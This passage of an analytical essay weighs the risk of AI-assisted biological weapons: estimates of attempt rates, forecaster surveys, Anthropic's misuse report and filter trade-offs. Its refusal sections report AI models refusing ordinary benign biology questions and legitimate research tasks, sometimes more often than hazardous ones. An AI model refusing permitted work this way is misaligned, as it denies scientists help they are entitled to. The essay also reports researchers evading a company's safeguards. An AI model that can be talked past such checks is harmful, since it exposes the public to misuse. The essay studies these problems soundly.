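- **Past interest in biological weapons.** A database of plots lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seemed to have science degrees. A colleague who studied past plots found about two cases in which someone with such a degree might have chosen an agent that spreads. From this Righetti derived a rate of about 0.01 per million.
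- **Other rare violence.** He assumed that attempts to start an epidemic are about as common worldwide as known plots by Americans to kill a US president, which gave about 0.1 per million.
- **Extreme beliefs.** He estimated how many people hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic, and how often people with extreme beliefs act on them violently. The result ran from 0.00002 to 0.01 per million, and he treated it as a lower bound because he had considered only three ideologies.

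He chose 0.03, which lies between the first two estimates, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. Nobody has observed the rate directly, and each comparison requires a judgement about which people or events are similar enough to count.

If Righetti's three rates apply to everyone in each group, between two and three people in the world begin a serious attempt to make an epidemic virus each year, or about 80 over 30 years. Most of them would have almost no chance of success. The database has 13 cases, covering biological agents of every kind, so either most attempts leave no public trace or Righetti's rates are too high. Most of the 80 would come from the largest and least educated group, for which he has the least evidence.

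Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates would attempt a biological attack at ten times the rate of other people with science degrees. He reasons that they are more likely to know such an attack is possible, and that people are more willing to start something they expect to finish. Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, fits this assumption, but one disputed case is little evidence for a tenfold difference. The assumption also conflicts with the view that scientific careers discourage violence. That view, if correct, would strengthen Amodei's argument.

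The strength of people's intent matters as well as their number. Righetti assumes that of those who put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. He based this on the length of past terrorist plots and on forecasters' opinions, then checked it roughly against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. Many of those who quit would presumably turn to an easier weapon, such as a bomb.

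This makes short laboratory trials more relevant than they might seem. The forecasters estimate that, without AI, most successes among people with science degrees would come from those who kept going for at least a year. An AI model would have to help people within three to six months to make a large difference to the group as a whole, because very few would persist for a year.

### What happens if the rate is different

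In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the rate of attempts among the two less trained groups. He says more people might be willing to try if they know that AI greatly improves their chances. That is plausible, but he has no data on how large the effect would be.

The results below come from multiplying the central values in the first table, changing only the rates of attempts.

| Assumption about who would try | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | Increase |
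|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's rates, doubled for less trained people once AI helps | 0.15% | 1.1% | 7 times |
| Righetti's rates, with no doubling | 0.15% | 0.7% | 4 times |
| Rates ten times lower, with the doubling | 0.015% | 0.11% | 7 times |
| Rates ten times lower, with no doubling | 0.015% | 0.07% | 4 times |
| The same rate for everyone, 0.03 per million, with no doubling | 0.06% | 0.7% | 12 times |

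Removing the doubling lowers the risk with AI by about 40%, but that risk is still more than four times the risk without AI. Most of the increase in Righetti's scenario therefore comes from people's greater ability, and would occur even if AI made no one more willing to attack.

If the rates are ten times lower, the yearly risk with AI falls to about 0.11%, or one epidemic in 900 years. AI still increases the risk sevenfold, because the risks with and without it fall by the same factor. Someone who shares Sprinzak's view of terrorists' motives can therefore accept everything Righetti says about skill and still think the danger is small. Someone who thinks the rates are ten times too low would expect an epidemic about every nine years. Even well-run laboratory trials of AI help cannot settle that disagreement.

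Giving everyone the same rate lowers the risk without AI, because trained biologists no longer contribute so much, but it hardly changes the risk with AI compared with the version that has no doubling. AI then increases the risk almost twelvefold. If skilled people are no more malicious than others, AI makes a bigger relative difference, as Amodei's argument would suggest.

In Righetti's figures, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk without AI, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people he counts. With AI, they account for about a fifth, and people with science degrees for about three fifths. If AI helped only the biologists, the total risk would rise from 0.15% to only 0.27%. This supports triggers that cover people with basic training, if a model can help them as much as the scenario assumes.

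Greater willingness to try adds little risk by itself. If AI doubled the rate of attempts among less trained people without improving anyone's skill, the yearly risk would rise only from 0.15% to 0.19%. In Righetti's own tests, raising either the skill or the attempt rate of people with science degrees alone left expected deaths in the thousands or low tens of thousands a year. Raising skill to 10% and the attempt rate to one per million together increased expected deaths to more than 100,000 a year.

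Amodei's "easy way to kill millions" is a much stronger assumption than Righetti's scenario, in which about nine in ten people with science degrees still could not make a virus. If everyone who tried could make and release one, Righetti's rates without any doubling would imply an epidemic about every two years, and rates ten times lower would imply one about every twenty years. So Amodei's argument does not depend on there being many malicious people if the method is easy enough. Evidence from trials so far is much closer to Righetti's scenario, or to no effect, than to a method that works for anyone.

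### What forecasters think

Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, published in 2025. Participants answered separate questions about each part of the problem, including how many people would try, without seeing his estimates.

The survey respondents' estimates of how often people with science degrees would try to start an epidemic ranged from about 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year. At the top of that range, such attempts would be more common among science graduates than murder is in the United States. Righetti thought some respondents had probably misunderstood the question, so he used the survey only as an upper bound. That was reasonable, but it meant the largest group of outside estimates had little influence on the rate that matters most to his result.

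The experts and the superforecasters did agree that biologists with doctorates were far more likely to try than other people. They may have had Ivins in mind, or reasoned, as Righetti did, that skilled people have more to gain from an attempt.

A smaller group of six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the calculation. One of the experts, Kathleen Vogel, considers AI-assisted weapons a remote possibility. The group's median estimates were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, somewhat below Righetti's. The experts also expected AI to help fewer people, and estimated that about 350,000 would be able to make a virus and carry out an attack in the AI scenario, compared with Righetti's 981,000.

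This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasons, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Some individuals' 90% ranges did not overlap at all, so they disagreed more than the similar medians suggest. The median in the Lugar survey also failed to reflect a minority with very high estimates. Forecasters can correct each other's careless mistakes, but none has seen enough attempts to know the true rate.

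### Why past attacks settle so little

The number of past cases depends heavily on what one counts. Righetti cites one count in which 14 terrorists or groups were interested in biological weapons in the twentieth century, and eight acquired them. A database of plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lists 130 attempts to obtain biological agents. Individuals made 48 of those attempts; 38 failed, and in the other ten the person obtained an agent but did not necessarily use it. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019.

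These cases are also a poor match for what Righetti is estimating, because they mostly involve agents that do not spread from person to person. He found no case of terrorists successfully using one that does. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax instead, possibly because a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. A lone attacker may have fewer people to protect and so might be more willing to use a contagious agent, but there are hardly any cases to check this against.

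The absence of an epidemic is weak evidence about the rate, because an epidemic would be unlikely under most of the estimates. If the yearly risk is 0.15%, the chance of no epidemic in 50 years is 93%. If the risk is ten times lower, the chance is 99%, and if it is ten times higher, 47%. Fifty years without an epidemic would therefore be unsurprising at any of these three risks, and would be clear evidence only against much higher estimates, of about 6% a year or more.

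The next decade may not be much more informative. Even if AI raised the risk to 1.05% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of ten years without an epidemic. Those years would not prove that the warnings were wrong or that AI companies' safeguards had worked.

Failed attempts should be more common than epidemics and so better evidence of how many people would try, but many never become public. Some people give up before anyone notices. American state and local police do not have to report every ideologically motivated plot they stop, and they may prefer not to publicise a case. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists he spoke to believed there were more than ten attempts a year. If they are right, the public record includes only a few per cent of attempts. It may include a larger share of attempts to make a virus,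 because these take longer and need more equipment.

Terrorism also comes in waves, so even an accurate count would be an uncertain guide to the future. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen a year in the 2010s. An average from the earlier years would have been far too low within a decade.

### Whether AI makes more people want to try

AI could increase the number of attempts by making success seem more likely, as Righetti assumes, or by drawing attention to biological weapons. Some of the studies he cites suggest that media coverage of suicides and mass shootings encourages imitation. American warnings seem to have had a similar effect on al-Qaeda. Frequent public statements that AI will soon help novices make such weapons could do the same.

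But publicity does not always have this effect. COVID-19 showed the world how much damage a virus can do, yet it does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or the Islamic State give more thought to biological weapons. Righetti notes that isolated individuals may react differently.

A person choosing a weapon also compares it with the alternatives. If AI makes both bombs and viruses easier to build, biological weapons may become no more attractive than before. Antonia Juelich's 2026 interviews with former members of Boko Haram fit this possibility. The fighters were willing to kill and knew how to use AI, but they used it to improve their existing methods, and none of the reported uses involved weapons meant to cause mass casualties.

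The interviews are weak evidence about lone attackers. Boko Haram is an organised movement that needs fighters and local support, so Sprinzak would have expected it to avoid starting an epidemic. Former members may also not know everything the group considered, or may not want to say. Righetti is more concerned about doomsday cults, violent environmentalists and people who think humanity should stop having children, and says some people with such beliefs have already experimented with AI. Experimenting with AI takes much less commitment than spending a month trying to make a virus.

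### The scientists in Anthropic's report

AI companies can see some behaviour that terrorism databases never record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

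All five involved working scientists, and none involved a novice:

- One application for research funding proposed changes that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the original requests.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help.
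- A user had Claude draft an entire funding application about how a family of viruses disables immune defences, in about an hour. The proposed change would have made the virus weaker, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.
- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with stated medical aims. One told Claude to keep the identity of some of the substances vague in progress reports.

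Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm. It presented the cases as evidence that researchers connected with "state actors of concern" were evading its controls, not as evidence of an imminent threat. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, cautioned that the cases do not show a weapons programme.

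Some of the coverage suggested more than Anthropic had claimed. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times report, referred to "several potential plots," but also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. "Plots" implies an intention that the company did not claim to have found. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that the company had "blocked five concerning chats." But the filters, which Anthropic had designed mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, let much of the work through, and the toxin research went ahead largely unimpeded.

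The scientists' secrecy is hard to interpret. They were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, so they had to hide their location to use Claude even for harmless research. Vague progress reports are more suspicious, but a scientist might also write them to protect unpublished work or follow an employer's rules.

Even if we knew what a scientist intended, we might not know what the work was for. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive science. In a state programme, the people who intend to make a weapon may never work in a laboratory or send a message to an AI model. An estimate of how many individuals are malicious, such as Righetti's, would miss this danger.

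The five cases therefore do little to confirm or refute his rates, which cover lone attackers acting without a state. They show that trained people want AI help with research that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and will break a company's rules to get it. Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, not as a representative sample, so they don't show that novices are uninterested.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It would be more relevant to Righetti's rates to count the untrained users who seek help with a biological weapon and measure how long they persist. The company would still have to separate serious attempts from curiosity, jokes and tests of the filters.

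## What it costs to trigger too early or too late

Nobody can count the people who would attempt a biological attack, and the laboratory trials leave a wide margin of error. A developer might still add safeguards on the grounds that a needless one does little harm, while a missing one could lead to a great many deaths. Anthropic reasoned this way when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic."

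*Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a blog post on AI and biology, applies the same reasoning to how much evidence to wait for. It argues that if missing a real danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm, then waiting for certainty carries a risk "that critics rarely put on the books."

### How far the argument goes

If a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, as in the earlier calculation, safeguards costing $100 million a year break even when they cut its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. Righetti's central estimates imply that AI without safeguards adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, so safeguards that removed this added risk would easily be worth their cost. If attempts are ten times rarer than he assumes, the safeguards would roughly break even.

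If the safeguards cost $1 billion a year once lost research is included, the break-even chance rises to 1%, and they fall just short of breaking even on Righetti's own estimate. But if the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, closer to a pandemic like COVID-19, the break-even chance falls to 0.01%. A pandemic of that size is, however, less likely than the smaller epidemics Righetti counts.

The answer therefore depends heavily on which disaster one imagines. Someone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any precaution against almost any threat, which is what Sprinzak disliked about 1990s spending.

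False alarms can also lead to deaths by delaying vaccines and treatments. Much of the research that looks dangerous is meant to protect people. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

### Spending after 2001

Critics of biodefence say governments have already paid for one false alarm. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that exaggerated threat assessments lead to "costly and ineffective programs," and cites several biosecurity projects begun after the September 11 attacks as examples. She does not name the projects or say what they cost, so her claim is hard to check. Some of these measures, like the spending of the 1990s, may also have helped in natural epidemics.

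An unnecessary biodefence programme may add to the danger as well as waste money, because training more people to work with dangerous agents creates more insiders who could misuse them. If the FBI was right, the sender of the anthrax letters worked in the US government's own biodefence programme. A chatbot filter doesn't carry this risk, since it trains nobody, but it does burden people who ask harmless questions.

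### Harmless questions that models refuse

SecureBio has built a test that measures both errors, described in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, of which 398 are high-risk requests that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 are benign requests that it should answer. The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models.

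Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily guarded models, which also refused high-risk prompts most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused 96.4% of the high-risk prompts but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones.

A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was much stricter. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that it answered 37.3% of the 144 benign prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% on 5 November, so it refused about 90 on the first date and about 62 on the second. On both dates it refused nearly 99% of the high-risk requests.

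These figures probably overstate how often the model would refuse an ordinary biology student. Ten of the 24 benign themes, such as general questions about virology or biosafety, are deliberately close to the boundary, and in the original study the strictest models' wrongful refusals were concentrated in those ten. But the figures understate how often the model would wrongly refuse specialists, because 149 of the 398 prompts that count as rightly refused concern research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to discuss.

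Other developers have made a different trade-off. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that Beam answered 97.2% of the benign prompts and refused 64.6% of the high-risk ones. In early November, Opus 5.5 refused about 137 more of the high-risk prompts than Beam did, and about 58 more of the benign ones.

The test probably makes the filter look better than it would in use, because it contains more dangerous prompts than harmless ones, while real users presumably ask far more harmless questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a million harmless questions near the boundary for every ten from someone planning an attack. A filter that refuses 43% of the harmless questions and 99% of the dangerous ones would refuse 430,000 harmless questions to stop about ten dangerous ones. This could still be worthwhile if one of the ten might have led to an epidemic. But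 if only one dangerous question arrived, the filter would refuse just as many harmless questions for a tenth of the benefit. To decide whether the filter is worthwhile, a developer therefore needs to estimate the number of attackers as well as the filter's error rates.

### What working scientists report

In September 2026 the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several AI models about a method of preparing patients' samples for genetic testing (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the method well, scored the best of these four answers at 85%, compared with 75% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5. He and Constantinides concluded that researchers in fields that Anthropic considers risky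 need a backup model.

This was a single question with a single grader. A larger test, LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Depending on the model and the software around it, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination of model and software refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who collaborated on the project, described his daily experience of using frontier AI as "one of frustration."

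If filters stop more legitimate research than disguised dangerous requests, they hinder scientists while providing only partial protection. Nobody has shown how much research this delays, though. A scientist whose request is refused may use another model or work without AI, and may lose an hour or a month. *RefusalBench* (2026), another test of refusals in biology, treats it as an open question whether refusals mainly impede legitimate research.

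The average trigger rate across all users greatly understates how often safeguards block biologists. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. For biologists, the system blocked almost every relevant question and passed it to a weaker model. In August the company rewrote its rules and retrained the filter, which cut these biology fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the improvement was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

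Much of the harm seems to come from imprecise filters, since some developers have made their models better at either answering benign prompts or refusing dangerous ones without making them worse at the other. Opus 5.5 answered 19 percentage points more of the benign prompts within a week and still refused almost every dangerous one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the high-risk prompts to 73.5% between May and July 2026, while its score on benign prompts hardly changed. These results weaken the complaint that safeguards must obstruct research, but they also mean that early users met refusals that better filters would have prevented. Anthropic argues that perfecting the filters first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

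Checking who is asking can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a programme, developed with the US government, that gives vetted life scientists a version of the model with fewer restrictions. At launch it covered only some American organisations, so scientists elsewhere still faced the stricter filters.

Vetting also comes closer to assessing intent, because it treats a person's identity and workplace as evidence of what they mean to do. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its September report on misuse, which said that safe access will require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy" (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Such checks should exclude most novices with bad intentions, but they are much weaker against an insider like Bruce Ivins, who would probably have passed them.

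### Mistakes that developers cannot undo

A company can correct mistakes on a model that runs on its own computers by tightening a filter, as Google seems to have done with Gemini, or by withdrawing the model. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity weakness. *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government then imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to take both models offline entirely. Fable 5 was back in use by August.

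A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded, force a new filter on them, or monitor them for misuse. None of the open-weight models in Marshall and colleagues' study refused even half of the high-risk prompts. They were less capable than the best closed models but were improving.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed rules for the biological data most useful for causing harm, partly because nobody can recall it once it is on the open web. They want to protect only a small portion of biological data and leave most of it open.

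The argument from unequal harms therefore supports some safeguards much better than others. Guarding a model's files barely burdens scientists, and a company can't reverse a theft, so this safeguard makes sense even on weak evidence of danger. A filter on borderline biology questions hinders scientists a lot, but the developer can adjust it within weeks. Starting with a strict filter is easier to defend if the developer keeps measuring false alarms and relaxes the filter when it can. But even on a hosted model, no one can take back an answer that has already helped an attacker, and the developer may not notice the misuse in time.

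Deciding whether to publish weights is harder. Publishing them by mistake can't be undone, but keeping them private also has a drawback, since Constantinides and Quick got their answers from open models. Once a capable open model exists, safeguards on other models protect less because an attacker can use the open one, yet they burden legitimate users just as much. The first developer to publish a dangerous model would therefore do more harm than the tenth, which is an argument for a trigger that applies to all developers, not just the careful ones.

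### Proposals that look beyond the model's abilities

Some critics and former officials want decisions to depend on more than a model's answers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to assess how a new technology affects the whole process of making a weapon. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report dated 8 December (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), proposes if-then thresholds for specialised biological software. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi argues that the government should agree in advance on what evidence should lead to what action.

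| Proposal | Intent | Skill | What people could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Not in the assessment, though inspections may disrupt people who already have it | Yes, at every stage of a project | What scientists can and cannot do with AI; purchases of controlled equipment; activity at suspected sites |
| Berke and colleagues | No | Only indirectly, since the thresholds concern what a tool can do | Results of tests on biological tools |
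| Panjabi | Partly, since ordering dangerous material is a step towards using it | Yes | Untrained people solving expert problems; orders to DNA suppliers and automated laboratories |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's assessment would cover which stage of a weapons project a technology speeds up, whether the benefit reaches later stages, and what new expertise the technology requires. This would correct the habit of testing only one early stage, but it still assumes that somebody wants to build the weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a longer chain of events that begins with an actor's "irresponsible, misguided, or malicious" intention.

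She would also rather strengthen existing policies than start by regulating the technology. Export controls force a secret programme to buy equipment from several sources, and the pieces may not work well together. The staff then have to do more experiments, which exposes gaps in what they know. She wants the treaty that bans biological weapons to include on-site inspections. These could help even if the inspectors found nothing, because past programmes stopped work, moved equipment or destroyed documents when they feared a visit.

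Both measures would not affect most AI users, so they would cause few of the false alarms that biologists complain about. They would also work better against governments and organised groups than against a lone attacker, who may never appear on an inspector's list. As she says, biological equipment has many peaceful uses and is easy to buy. Her wish to observe scientists at work before writing rules is reasonable for a model whose owner can change it later, but riskier for one that a developer is about to publish, because the results might come too late.

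RAND's proposal is closer to the companies' own triggers. It covers tools such as programs that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate, and it links specific dangerous abilities to specific policy responses. Berke and colleagues say that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances in such technology. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes an earlier workshop whose participants strongly supported such thresholds and wanted measurable indicators instead of broad hypothetical scenarios. Using these indicators would avoid one fault of the 1990s exercises, which started from a dramatic story, but it would not show how many people want to use a dangerous ability.

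Another RAND report, from August 2026, comes closer to addressing attackers' intent. According to Owens (2026) in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, it proposes nine measures, including tiered access to the most dangerous data. The report also treats preparation for epidemics as a deterrent, presumably because an attack that doctors can contain quickly is less attractive. Whether this would deter someone who wants to cause fear is uncertain. Little of the preparation would be wasted after a false alarm, though, because the same hospitals and laboratories are needed in a natural epidemic.

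### Panjabi's triggers

Panjabi bases his proposal on a decision he made in 2023. Bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to tell President Biden immediately. If this was the start of a pandemic, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi advised waiting. His team had already agreed that the trigger for action was sustained spread between people, and records from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

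In this case a trigger prevented an expensive false alarm. It worked because the sign was specific and hospitals already collected the data. Panjabi proposes three signs for AI and biology, each paired with an action:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement. The action is independent testing of models before release.
- Someone orders a worrying AI-generated genetic sequence from a supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. The action is to build ways of marking and tracing the output of biological design tools.
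- Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The action is wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of machines that produce DNA.

He deliberately leaves out cases where a model only answers a dangerous question. His signs concern what people do with the answer, which addresses the objection that written tests are a poor measure of laboratory skill. The second sign is also some evidence of intent, since placing an order takes more commitment than typing a question, although the customer could be a legitimate scientist.

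The signs are less clear than the one he used in 2023. He does not say how many novices would have to succeed, or at what, before the first sign counts. Active Site's trial found hints that AI helped novices grow cells, and officials could easily disagree about whether that qualifies. Proving the third sign might require another large laboratory trial.

Some of the actions would also have to come before the signs meant to trigger them. Officials cannot know that someone has ordered an AI-generated sequence unless they can already trace it, and they are unlikely to find out what a novice can do with a model unless somebody tests it. Panjabi's plan therefore makes more sense if governments pay for testing and tracing now and delay the more burdensome restrictions until that work reveals a warning sign.

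### Thresholds in law

In late 2026 the United States relied mostly on voluntary arrangements for biological risks from AI. Bettelheim and Owens describe optional consultations between companies and federal officials. On 6 October, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi notes that it leaves the companies largely responsible for deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on. The government's intervention against Fable 5 had legal force, but it responded to a cybersecurity concern, not a biological threshold.

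Screening DNA orders was also voluntary. A bill in the Senate would require suppliers to screen orders and verify their customers, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. As of October, the bill had not advanced since January.

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. These risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon. Each company still chooses its own thresholds. The act covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. That standard excludes far-fetched scenarios but does not require anyone to estimate how many people would attack.

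The European Union's AI Act deals with likelihood more directly, defining risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Its obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act sets no biological threshold, but a company that considered only what its model can do, and not how likely anyone is to misuse it, would leave out the probability part of the definition.
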